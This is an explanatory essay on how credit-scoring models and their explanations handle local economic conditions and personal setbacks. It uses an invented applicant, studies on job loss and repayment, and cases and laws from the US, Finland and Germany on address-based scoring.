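# Explaining algorithmic credit decisions in the light of local economic conditions and personal circumstances

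## What does a credit model's explanation tell a refused applicant?

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. The lender turns facts from the application and the applicant's credit record into a credit score, a single number that ranks applicants by that estimate. The practice began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers had adopted it, as the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) recounts.

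A refused applicant usually gets some explanation, and in the US the law requires one. It tends to be a short list of items from the credit record, such as a missed payment, a card close to its limit or a short time in the job. The list seldom includes economic conditions where the applicant lives, or personal circumstances such as illness, divorce or caring duties. A contextual explanation would relate the decision to these factors. Such explanations are rare largely because of what happens to an application before the decision is explained.

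### From application to decision

The older tool, still in wide use, is the scorecard, a table of points. To build one, an analyst gathers the records of past borrowers, marks which ones defaulted, and looks for the items of information, called features, that best separate them from those who didn't. The analyst divides each feature into ranges and assigns each range a number of points. An applicant's score is the sum of their points. The points come from logistic regression, a standard method that fits weights to the features so that the weighted sum tracks the odds of default. According to the Federal Reserve, a typical model has eight to fifteen features.

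Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two such scorecards from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. On the hand-made one, a person gains 8 points for having no payment 30 to 59 days late in the past two years and loses 14 for having one. Using at most a tenth of the available credit adds 26 points, and using 90% or more subtracts 27. Income matters much less, ranging from minus 3 points in the lowest bracket to plus 5 in the highest. Every 20 points double the estimated odds of repayment, so one late payment, which lowers the score by 22 points, cuts those odds by slightly more than half.

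Each lender decides by comparing the score with a cut-off it has chosen to suit its business, so the same applicant can pass at one bank and fail at another.

A machine-learning model replaces the table of points with a function that a computer builds from the data. A common type in credit is the gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its main advantage is that features can interact. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that, on a traditional scorecard, using 85% of one's credit counts the same in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent arrears. Boosted trees can treat the two cases differently.

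This seems to improve predictions. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, combined boosted trees with a neural network and used 79 features from US credit files to predict who would fall 90 days or more behind on a debt within two years. Given one borrower who fell behind and one who did not, their model ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time on average, against about 85% for a widely used conventional score. But it used the same kind of information as conventional scores, so it leaves out a factory closure just as the old table of points did. The new model also has no such table, so nobody can look up how many points a late payment took off, and the lender needs some further method to work out the reasons for a refusal.

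### Three forms of explanation

In the technical literature, a "local" explanation is an explanation of one decision, and a "global" explanation describes how the model behaves overall. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, uses the terms this way. "Local" does not refer to geography here, so a local explanation of a refusal in Ohio need not mention Ohio.

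The oldest form of explanation is the list of principal reasons, the main factors behind a refusal. In the US, lenders give these reasons in the adverse action notice, the letter they must send after refusing credit or worsening its terms. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that lenders in practice give no more than four reasons, in stock phrases such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy". A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Reasons that refer to local or personal context face a stricter limit, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) draws from the official interpretation of the US rules. Where a scoring system made the decision, the reasons may relate only to factors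 that the lender actually scored, so a factory closure cannot be a principal reason if no feature records it.

Attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, divide a score among the features that produced it. This always requires a comparison group, because a feature can lower a score only relative to the values that some other applicants have. Applicants may never see the shares, since a lender can use them internally to choose the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues describe one such procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo. It divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among groups of related features, and the notice lists the groups with the largest shares.

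A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Ideally, the change is as small as possible and everything else stays the same. Wachter et al. wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they thought a counterfactual could do all three without anyone having to understand the model's inner workings.

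### Maria's refusal

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Maria lives in a town that has lost its main employer. She missed a payment 10 months ago, she uses 80% of her card limit, and she has been in a new job for 6 months. Her lender uses this formula:

Score = 500 + 2 × months since last missed payment (at most 60) − card utilisation in percent + months in current job (at most 60)

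It approves anyone with 500 or more. Maria's score is 500 + 20 − 80 + 6 = 446, and the lender refuses her.

A notice with principal reasons might list "time since last missed payment", "proportion of card limit in use" and "length of employment". If the missed payment is a clerical error, Maria now knows to dispute it. She does not learn how much each item counted, that she fell 54 points short, or how the lender interprets her card balance. The Federal Reserve notes that high utilisation may reflect a setback, such as a loss of income, or an inability to manage debt. Most people would consider these quite different, and would probably guess that someone in Maria's town had suffered a setback, but the formula deducts 80 points in either case.

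To calculate an attribution, someone has to choose a comparison group. Suppose the lender chooses applicants who only just passed, and their average points are as follows.

| Feature | Maria | Her points | Average points of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last missed payment | 10 months ago | +20 | +48 | −28 |
| Card utilisation | 80% | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| Current job | 6 months | +6 | +20 | −14 |
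| Score, with the base of 500 | | 446 | 508 | −62 |

She can now see how much each factor hurt her application, with the missed payment hurting it most and her short time in the job least. But the order depends on the comparison group, as Sudjianto and Burakov show with a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of the available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the delinquency came first. When the comparison was with people who had passed with more similar delinquency histories, and who used only 27% of their credit on average, card use came first. The applicant's record and the model were the same both times. One simulated case cannot show how often this happens to real applicants, but it does show that "the main reason" depends partly on which comparison group someone chooses.

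Maria's formula only adds and subtracts, so at least dividing the score among its features is simple. It is harder when features interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise a risk measure by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If the 4 is split evenly, the short history and the utilisation get 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the utilisation would remove the full 4. The notice would not prompt an applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong to check it.

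A counterfactual explanation would give Maria a target. The lender would have approved her if her card utilisation had been 26% instead of 80%. On a limit of $5,000, that means paying off $2,700, which is a lot for someone who may have been living on the card. Other counterfactuals are just as true. She would also have been approved if her last missed payment had been 37 months ago, or if she had been in her job for 60 months.

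Each of these counterfactuals assumes that nothing else changes, but in practice other things do. If Maria waits and pays on time, with her card balance unchanged, she gains 2 points a month for the receding missed payment and 1 for the job, and she reaches 500 after 18 months. The counterfactual about the missed payment alone would suggest 27 months. A counterfactual can also make approval look closer than it is. Someone told only to bring down a card balance might well take a better-paid job to do it, which would set the months in her job back to zero. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves out what the applicant must not change can lead her to take a step that defeats the purpose. They also point to facts about a person's life that the model cannot take into account, such as a sick relative or a job that someone needs for its health insurance. In *Towards Realistic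 Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) criticises the usual ways of computing such advice on the grounds that a change is harder for some people than for others and that actions take time to have an effect.

None of the three explanations mentions the employer that closed, because the formula has no term for the closure. A faithful explanation reports what the model used and how, so a faithful explanation of Maria's score cannot include the closure. I think many complaints about cold or meaningless refusal letters mistake this kind of omission for a failure of explanation.

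### Model, explanation and process

If the closure ought to count, it could enter the scoring model, the explanation of the score, or the process by which an applicant can be heard.

Adding a feature such as local unemployment to the model might not help Maria at all. The score estimates risk regardless of fault, so if people in hard-hit towns default more often, the new feature will lower her score. Suppose it subtracts 2 points for each percentage point by which local unemployment exceeds the national rate. If her town's rate is five percentage points above the national rate, her score drops to 436. Her notice might not change, however. If applicants who barely passed live in places with average unemployment, the new feature accounts for 10 points of the gap, less than any of the other three, and a notice with three reasons would omit it. A different feature, one that discounts payments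 missed soon after a mass layoff, would raise her score, but it would have to add 54 points to change the outcome.

Accounting for the closure in the explanation does not change the score. The lender could compare Maria with applicants from her own town who just passed, many of whom will also have started new jobs recently. If they average 8 months in their jobs, her short employment accounts for 2 points of her gap instead of 14, and she learns that it is ordinary for the town. That may describe her position more accurately, but she still has 446 points and no loan. The lender could also mention the closure in the letter, but it would have to word this carefully, since a reader could easily take a sympathetic sentence to mean that someone had weighed the closure when nobody had. Personal circumstances bring a further difficulty, because the lender can only mention what it knows. Barocas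 and colleagues see a paradox here, since the lender would have to collect information about someone's health, family and plans to fit an explanation to them, and the applicant would have to give up some privacy to get a more useful letter.

The process is everything around the score, including whether Maria can reply to the letter and whether a person with authority reads what she writes. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, financial firms are expected under recent policy documents on AI to offer channels for complaints and redress, as well as simple explanations. Before scoring, loan officers went through each application by hand, which gave applicants a hearing of sorts. The Federal Reserve says this older method may catch credit report errors that scoring does not, but is expensive and inconsistent, since officers differ in which factors they consider and how they trade them off.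 If Maria's lender has a channel for complaints, she can send in the layoff notice and her new payslips, and a reviewer may approve the loan with her score still at 446 points. The formula and the software that writes the letters stay the same, so a neighbour with the same record who does not write in will get the same refusal she did.

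## Do local conditions and personal setbacks help predict repayment?

A reviewer can approve Maria's loan without changing the formula. Including her town's economic troubles in the score is a bigger step, and the usual argument for it is that it would make the score more accurate. There is fairly strong evidence that people miss more payments after they lose a job or become seriously ill. The evidence is more mixed on whether local economic conditions improve predictions much once a lender has someone's credit record. There seems to be very little direct evidence on the question that matters most to Maria, which is whether a payment missed because of a layoff is a weaker sign of future missed payments than one missed for some other reason.

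### What a credit record leaves out

Avery, Bostic and colleagues (2000), in *Credit Scoring*, used a national sample of files from credit bureaus, the companies that collect borrowers' payment histories. They found that local economic factors correlated significantly with credit scores, and saw this as a sign of possible omitted-variable bias. This bias arises when a model has no feature for something that affects repayment, so the weights on other features absorb part of its effect. Suppose a region goes through a slump while a lender is collecting its data, and many people there have short credit histories. The slump increases defaults, but a model without a feature for it will give too much weight to short histories, which lowers the scores of applicants with short histories in every region.

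Avery, Calem and Canner (2004), in *Consumer credit scoring*, considered both local circumstances and "trigger events", meaning events in a borrower's life that can set off repayment problems. Their evidence, again from a national sample of credit records, suggested that leaving these out can make a scoring model less effective. They also saw practical difficulties in including them, largely because of the inherent limitations of the credit bureaus' databases. A credit file covers debts and payments, so a layoff usually shows up only through its effects on them.

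An invented example shows how knowing about trigger events could help a lender. In it, 1,000 applicants each missed one payment last year. Half of them missed it after a mass layoff and have since found work, and 50 of these 500 will default on a new loan. Of the other 500, 100 will default. A lender that knows only about the missed payments will put everyone's risk at 15%, while one that also knows about the layoffs can put it at 10% for the first group and 20% for the second, and can approve more of the first group and fewer of the second. If 75 people in each group were going to default, knowing about the layoffs would not improve the prediction.

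### After a job loss or an illness

Credit files lack some of the information needed to study how setbacks affect repayment. In *Employment shocks and financial difficulty*, a research note for the UK's financial regulator, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and O'Brien (2024) matched an annual household survey to monthly credit files for 17,560 adults between 2009 and 2021 and examined how each person's payments changed around the time they left work. Comparing each person with themselves over time removes the influence of stable traits, such as carelessness about bills. The outcome measured below is being at least 30 days late on any credit payment.

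| Reason for leaving work | People | Largest rise in the share who were late |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1,036 | 3.8 percentage points |
| Long-term sickness or disability | 258 | 7.2 percentage points |
| Retirement | 1,606 | No significant change |
| Family or home care | 533 | No significant change |
| Full-time study | 325 | No significant change |

Across the whole sample, 4.2% of borrowers were late in this sense. The risk was about 1.9 times as high after a job loss and 2.7 times as high after leaving work through sickness. Both effects peaked five months after the person stopped working and lasted up to about a year. These are large increases, but even with the rise to 8% after a job loss, more than nine in ten people still paid on time. The groups of carers and students were fairly small, so a modest rise among them could have gone undetected.

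The rise after leaving work varied a lot between people. It was larger for those with low incomes and those whose debts exceeded a month's net income. People on medium or high incomes had no clear rise, presumably because they could draw on savings or a partner's earnings. A feature that recorded only "lost a job" would therefore treat very different situations alike.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons and O'Brien also found no significant change in how much people used credit cards and overdrafts after they lost a job or became too ill to work. They take this to mean that the arrears came mainly from lost income rather than new borrowing. This makes Maria's card balance harder to interpret. People in this sample did not typically use their cards more after losing a job, so someone in a hard-hit town who uses 80% of her limit did not necessarily live on the card while she was out of work.

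Arrears began to rise shortly before people stopped working. Other troubles may have come first, or people may have misremembered the month they left, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons and O'Brien do not claim that leaving work caused the missed payments. A lender can still use the correlation to predict repayment without knowing its cause, as long as it continues to hold. The timing matters more if the lender wants to excuse a missed payment, because a layoff can't fully explain trouble that started before it.

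Mortgages show a similar pattern. Möhlmann and Vogel (2024), in *Late payments on mortgage loans and unemployment*, a technical paper from Germany's central bank, used about 30,000 survey responses from people in households with a mortgage. Unemployed people were 3.3 percentage points more likely than others to report late payments for financial reasons. When Möhlmann and Vogel compared the same people over time, the gap shrank to 1.9 points, a rise from about 1% to about 3%. The other 1.4 points probably reflect differences between the kinds of people who lose jobs and those who keep them.

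In the German data, each further month of unemployment added about 0.1 points to the risk, which looks more like savings running down than a sudden shock. The effect was insignificant for households that spent less than 10% of their income on debt payments and strongest for those that spent between 30% and 40%.

Möhlmann and Vogel compare their result with earlier US research, which estimated the effect of unemployment on mortgage default at about 5 percentage points. They had expected a smaller effect in Germany, where unemployment insurance replaces 60 to 67% of lost income for up to a year and lenders can pursue a defaulting borrower's assets beyond the house. If they are right about the reasons, the risk of default after a layoff depends on local rules, and a lender can't simply apply a weight for job loss estimated from another country's data.

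Neither study quite fits Maria's case. The German survey does not record why people lost their jobs, so it can't distinguish a factory closure from a resignation. According to the UK study, its averages may not hold in a large downturn, when different kinds of people lose their jobs. Both studies mainly show what happens during a setback, whereas Maria has been back at work for six months. Her lender needs to know how people who have recovered from a layoff repay their next loan, compared with people who have the same credit record but no layoff to explain it.

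### Place or person?

Some places have far more missed payments than others, but local conditions may not be the cause, because the people who live there may differ in ways that would affect their repayment wherever they lived. Studying people who move can help separate the two explanations. If local conditions affect repayment, movers should start to repay more like their new neighbours. Keys, Mahoney and Yang tested this in *What Determines Consumer Financial Distress?* (2023). They found that movers became only slightly more like their new neighbours in defaults and debts in collection, though place had a sizeable effect on personal bankruptcy.

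Where someone grew up seems to matter more. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) also studied people who had moved, in *Credit Access in the United States*, and estimated that childhood exposure to a place accounts for around 50% of the differences in missed payments between hometowns. Their data link credit records to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* In a later version, Bakker and colleagues report that large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown have already emerged by age 25, mainly because some groups miss more payments in early adulthood.

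The counties where children grow up to repay their debts are also the ones where they tend to rise up the income ladder, but adult income accounted for only a small part of that relationship. Growing up where others are likely to repay improved people's credit outcomes even if they did not earn more as adults.

The two movers studies are compatible, because something that forms in childhood would stay with a person who moves at 35. Together, they weaken the case for scoring people by their county's current unemployment rate. They suggest that a person's hometown could improve predictions, but a lender that used it would penalize applicants for where their parents lived. Hometown, like current address, could also act as a proxy for race.

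None of this means that economic conditions are irrelevant. A movers study compares places, and a recession can hit every place at once.

### Adding the economy to a model

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested how well a model trained in good years performs in a crisis. The data came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from US lenders. In the main test, Tan trained the model on Fannie Mae loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested it on loans made from 2007 to 2009. The model used data from a loan's first twelve months to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind in the next two years. This was a severe test because the default rate rose from 1.3% for loans made in 2004 to 9.8% for those made in 2007.

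The measure of success was AUC ("area under the curve"), the share of pairs, each with one defaulter and one non-defaulter, that the model ranks correctly. The 91% that Albanesi and Vamossy reported is therefore an AUC of 0.91. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC and still be badly wrong about how many people will default.

Tan added two pieces of economic information, the national unemployment rate and the change in national house prices over a year, and did so in two ways. The simple way was to give them to the model as extra input columns, next to features such as the borrower's arrears. The other way was to let them control how much past behaviour counts. A stripped-down version of this second method keeps a running total for each borrower:

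New total = r × last month's total + w × this month's arrears

Here r, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old trouble fades, and w sets how heavily new trouble counts. An ordinary model would keep both fixed, whereas Tan's model lets them change with unemployment and house prices. Small changes in r have a large effect. For illustration, a late payment retains about 28% of its original weight after twelve months if r is 0.90, and about 69% if r is 0.97. Tan's actual model runs many such totals side by side, some with an adjustable r and others with an adjustable w, and also records the worst trouble so far.

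| Loans tested | How the model used the economic data | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, same years as the training loans | Extra columns | +0.0167 |
| Fannie Mae, same years as the training loans | Weighting past behaviour | +0.013 to +0.014 |
| Fannie Mae, crisis years | Extra columns | −0.0020 |
| Fannie Mae, crisis years | Weighting past behaviour | +0.015 to +0.021 |
| Freddie Mac, crisis years | Weighting past behaviour | +0.006 to +0.013 |

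So the extra columns slightly improved predictions in familiar conditions and slightly worsened them in the crisis. Tan attributes this to the model's decision trees, whose thresholds were set on data from the boom, when unemployment ranged only from 4.4% to 5.6%. A tree might split at 5%, for example, but it would then treat a rate of 10% the same as 5.6%.

The Freddie Mac result gives the most reliable estimate of the gain, because Tan fixed the whole plan, including the standard for success, before running the test. In the Fannie Mae test, Tan added three of the five repeat runs after seeing the first results. All the gains the table shows from weighting past behaviour were measured by averaging five versions of the final model. Of ten unaveraged versions in the Fannie Mae crisis test, six clearly improved, three got worse and one barely changed, so a lender that trained a single model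 this way could well have made its predictions worse.

These small gains would have changed some decisions. If a lender had approved the safest 80% of the Fannie Mae crisis loans, the new model would have reversed the decision on 3.4 to 4.8% of all the loans and avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals. With 90% approved, the new model did not consistently reduce defaults.

Tan's most relevant test for applicants like Maria replaced the national figures with figures for each borrower's state. The overall gain in the crisis remained, but the state figures added nothing to it, and the model did not clearly get better at ranking borrowers whose loans dated from the same period. Most of the gain came from identifying which periods had riskier loans. State figures helped when the test and training loans came from the same years, but adding them as plain columns made predictions worse in the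 crisis, as it had with the national figures.

This is little help to a lender deciding between two people who apply on the same day, since both face the same national economy. However, when a town of 20,000 loses its main employer, the state's unemployment rate may hardly move, so Tan's result leaves open whether county or town data would predict repayment better.

The pandemic shows another limit of using unemployment to predict defaults. US unemployment jumped to 14.8% in 2020, but it fell again within months, house prices boomed, and many borrowers could pause their payments. The loans Tan tested, made in 2020 and 2021, had default rates of only 0.68% and 1.00%. The weighting method improved AUC by 0.004 to 0.005 for Fannie Mae and did not clearly improve it for Freddie Mac. These figures are hard to interpret because the payment pauses also changed how lenders recorded distress. Still,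 a model that treated high unemployment as high risk would have predicted many more defaults than were recorded.

### Two opposite effects on Maria's score

Adding context to a model can lower Maria's score as well as raise it. In Tan's example of adjustable weights, a $1,000 spike in exposure during a recession counts as much against a borrower as a $10,000 spike in good times. The method can make the weights harsher or more lenient, depending on the data.

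Maria's score is 446 and she needs 500. Suppose her lender deducts 5 points, rather than the 2 assumed earlier, for each percentage point by which county unemployment exceeds the national rate. Unemployment is 9% in her county and 4% nationally, so she loses 25 points and falls to 421.

Suppose the lender leaves out county unemployment and looks at the missed payment instead. In the original formula, someone whose last missed payment was at least 60 months ago gets 120 points. Maria gets 20, so the missed payment lowers her score by 100 points. If the lender halves that loss because the missed payment followed a mass layoff, her score rises by 50 points to 496, and she is still narrowly refused.

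The last column of the table assumes that she pays on time, keeps her job and leaves her card balance as it is, and that the unemployment rates don't change.

| Version of the formula | Maria's score today | Months until she reaches 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 446 | 18 |
| With the unemployment penalty | 421 | 27 |
| With the layoff discount | 496 | 2 |
| With both | 471 | 15 |

Both changes take local conditions into account, but the penalty adds nine months to Maria's wait and the discount removes sixteen. The penalty applies to everyone in the county, including a nurse with a secure hospital job, and doesn't change how applicants within the county rank against each other. The discount applies only to people who missed a payment after a layoff, so it can move Maria ahead of a neighbour who missed one for another reason.

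Timing explains much of the conflict. The UK and German results suggest that an accurate model should raise someone's estimated risk while they are out of work. Once they find a new job, the argument for a discount becomes plausible, because the cause of the missed payment may have gone. The UK finding that arrears stay elevated for up to about a year gives this argument some support. The US research on hometowns is evidence against a discount, since it suggests that repayment partly reflects lasting differences between people that income doesn't explain.

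A researcher could test the discount directly by studying past borrowers who had each missed a payment and since returned to work. Among borrowers with otherwise similar records, the researcher would compare how well those who had gone through a mass layoff and those who had not repaid their next loan. If the laid-off group defaulted less, the discount would make the score more accurate as well as more lenient. The test is simple in principle, but it would require employment histories linked to credit files, and a lender that wanted to use the result would need the same information about each new applicant.

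## Why do lenders often leave place and personal setbacks out of the score?

Maria's lender can't discount the payment she missed after a layoff unless it knows about the layoff, which ordinary credit data wouldn't show. The lender could quickly look up local unemployment using the address on her application. But using an address is risky because in many places it is also a fairly good guide to someone's race or national origin.

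### Finding out about a setback

According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* (2010), US credit files generally contain identifying details such as name and address, the history of each loan or bill, public records such as bankruptcies, reports from collection agencies, and enquiries from lenders. None of these explains why a payment was late. Lenders' own records had gaps too. Card issuers often asked for an applicant's income but generally did not verify it, and they seldom asked again unless the customer wanted a higher limit.

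An applicant could tell the lender about a setback, but the lender would have to pay to check the claim. Suppose it costs $30 to read a layoff notice and call the former employer, and one check in four leads to an approval the lender would not otherwise have made. Each extra customer then costs $120 in checks. If a credit card earns the lender $60 a year, that is two years' profit, though $120 would hardly matter on a mortgage.

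A lender that skips the checks gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier invented example, the 500 applicants who missed a payment because of a layoff had a default risk of 10%, and the other 500 had a risk of 20%. If half of the second group falsely claim a layoff, and they default as often as the rest of their group, the risk among all those claiming a layoff rises to 13.3%. If everyone claims one, it rises to 15%, and the honest applicants lose their discount because the lender can no longer use the claim to tell the two groups apart.

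Disclosing a personal setback can also hurt the applicant. Someone who mentions cancer to excuse a missed payment has told the lender about a condition that might return. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report from the German Bundestag's legal affairs committee, includes a draft resolution about people who have recovered from cancer but still face refusals or surcharges when they apply for loans or insurance. The resolution calls for a law that would let them keep a past illness to themselves after a set period. France, Belgium and several other countries already have such laws. Some applicants may therefore want to keep an illness private, even though others want the lender to consider it.

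### Small areas and old figures

Local conditions raise fewer questions of honesty, but they are hard to measure for a single town. Suppose a lender has 200 borrowers in a town where the true default rate is 5%, the same as everywhere else. Chance alone could easily produce a recorded rate anywhere from 2% to 8%, so the lender can't tell whether the town is unusual. With 20,000 borrowers the range shrinks to between 4.7% and 5.3%, but few lenders have that many customers in one town. They can pool towns into a county or a state, but the combined rate then hides the effect of a factory closing in one of them.

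Local figures also go out of date. When the Federal Reserve studied where card limits were cut in 2007 and 2008, it described the neighbourhoods using 2000 census data. A lender using figures that old might score Maria's town as it was before the employer left. Monthly figures help, but even these can mislead when conditions change as fast as they did in 2020.

### How leniency can turn into redlining

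Redlining means denying credit to particular neighbourhoods on a discriminatory basis, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group. A lender can produce a similar pattern without using race, because an address can act as a proxy for it.

This can happen even when the lender means well. An analyst might add local unemployment to a model, hoping it will treat missed payments in hard-hit towns more leniently. But the fitting procedure gives the new feature whatever weight best predicts default, so the feature may become a penalty on everyone in the area, like the one in Maria's county. Such a penalty can also hurt one ethnic group more than another.

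Suppose two counties have 1,000 loan applicants each. In the first, unemployment is high and 600 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. In the second, unemployment is low and 200 do. The lender initially refuses 30% of every group. It then deducts points for high local unemployment, which raises refusals in the first county to 40% for everyone. Across both counties, the refusal rate is now 37.5% for minority applicants and 33.3% for the rest. The deduction has created a gap between ethnic groups even though the model treats neighbours with the same record identically.

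A US lender would struggle to notice this gap in its card business. Regulation B, the main set of federal rules against credit discrimination, generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity except for home mortgages. The lender could estimate race from names and addresses, but it could not check the estimates against its own records.

### American Express and other people's debts

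In October 2008, American Express told Kevin Johnson, who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta, that it was lowering his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 (UPI, 2009). One reason the company gave was that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor repayment history. It did not tell him which shops it meant, so he could not dispute the reason or change where he shopped.

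American Express had also been looking at home prices in customers' areas, according to The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009). It considered these local conditions to limit its losses in a recession, not to make allowances for customers. Robert Manning, a critic of the card industry, pointed out another problem with judging people by their shopping. Someone who switches to a discount store in hard times may be managing their money well.

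How American Express used the shopping data is still somewhat unclear. In ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009), the company acknowledged that shopping patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some cuts and said it had stopped using them. It later retracted that acknowledgement, according to Consumerist's *AmEx Denies Existence Of A Store Blacklist*, and told The New York Times that it had been wrong to imply in its letters that it looked at specific merchants. The Federal Reserve later described an unnamed issuer that had compared cardholders with similar customers who shopped at the same merchants. That issuer used anonymous codes, some of which identified individual stores. If it was American Express, the company could have judged Johnson by where he shopped without having a list of store names.

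Spending can also reveal personal circumstances. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission took action against CompuCredit, a lender to people with poor credit, for failing to disclose that it might cut customers' limits for using their cards at certain businesses. The New York Times lists marriage counsellors among those businesses, along with tyre repair shops and pawnshops, so a couple could have lost credit for seeking help with their marriage.

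Congress asked the Federal Reserve how common such practices were. In a mandatory survey of 175 card issuers, including the 100 largest, it found that six had used at least one of the practices to cut credit limits in the previous three years.

| Information used | Issuers, November 2006 to November 2009 | Cardholders with a lower limit, November 2007 to November 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad type of transaction | 5 | 124,485 |
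| Identity of the customer's mortgage lender | 3 | 107,777 |
| Identity of the merchant | 3 | 90,388 |
| Location of the transaction | 1 | 12,380 |

In November 2009, only two issuers still used any of these practices to cut credit limits. Together they had 53 million active accounts and cut about 340,000 limits that month, fewer than 1,900 of them at least partly because of these practices. The true influence may have been larger, because the Federal Reserve counted a cardholder as affected only if an adverse action notice gave the practice as a reason. This count would leave out a feature that took a few points off millions of scores but was never among the few reasons listed.

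In the survey, issuers also told the Federal Reserve that bad publicity had deterred them from using some of this information. The Federal Reserve added that fair-lending law may deter them from sorting customers by geography, but warned that a ban could block useful innovations in managing risk.

It is still unknown whether the practices hurt minority customers more. Credit limits fell for 11.1% of minority cardholders and 7.9% of non-Hispanic white cardholders between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, but these figures cover cuts for any reason and do not adjust for differences in credit risk. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued that the Federal Reserve could have explored the question in more depth.

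### A refusal in rural Finland

In July 2015, a man in his thirties living in a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. Neither the credit company, Svea Ekonomi, nor the national default register had any record of him missing a payment, but the company refused him without asking about his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an outside scoring service had rated him on factors such as his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The service gave fewer points to members of groups in which more people had poor credit histories.

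Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi on 21 March 2018 (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). It found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company failed to comply. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did. The company had defended its method on economic grounds. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, told Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, that other lenders appeared to use similar scoring.

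The case does not cleanly test whether lenders may use location, because the man would have received the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language, and AlgorithmWatch does not report that an urban address would have been enough. The tribunal still criticised the use of his address, holding that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistics. This seems too strong as a claim about groups, since the US research on hometowns found large differences in repayment between places. It is more convincing as a claim about how lenders should treat an applicant like this man, who had a clean record and could have been asked about his income.

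### Germany's ban on address data

Germany used to allow credit scores based partly on addresses, as long as the address was not the only data used and the person was told beforehand. The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act prohibits any use of address data in such scores. Parliament passed it on 17 April 2026 as part of a larger consumer credit act, according to the law firm Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official law gazette, published the act on 18 May, and under the committee's text the scoring rules take effect on 20 November 2026.

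A lender needs an address to look up unemployment in an applicant's area, so the ban presumably also covers features for local conditions. It has no exception for features that would help the applicant.

The same section bars scores from using health data or payments into and out of bank accounts. Account data would be one of the easiest ways to spot a job loss, because the wages stop arriving. The section does not ban information about employment, but a lender must be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that any personal data it uses matter for the prediction. A discount for layoffs would therefore need the kind of evidence that researchers have not yet supplied. Applicants have the right to state their view of a decision based on a score and to have a person decide.

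Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected that a ban without exceptions would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and work against consumers' interests. Creditreform Boniversum, a credit bureau, asked parliament to keep the old rule on addresses, including the duty to inform people, according to the public register of lobbying (Lobbyregister, 2025). The objection about fraud has some force, since an address helps to confirm an applicant's identity. But it supports an exception only for fraud checks, not for estimating someone's ability to repay.

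### The US rule change of 2026

The United States has moved in the other direction. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published amendments that removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation, effective 21 July. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disproportionately hurts a protected group.

Under the old official interpretation, a lender could break the law in this way without intending to discriminate. It could defend itself by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need just as well. If someone had challenged the unemployment deduction in the two invented counties, and a court had found the gap between 37.5% and 33.3% large enough to matter, the lender would have had to show that the deduction served such a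 need. This would have been hard for a lender whose tests resembled Tan's, in which state unemployment figures did not improve predictions in the crisis.

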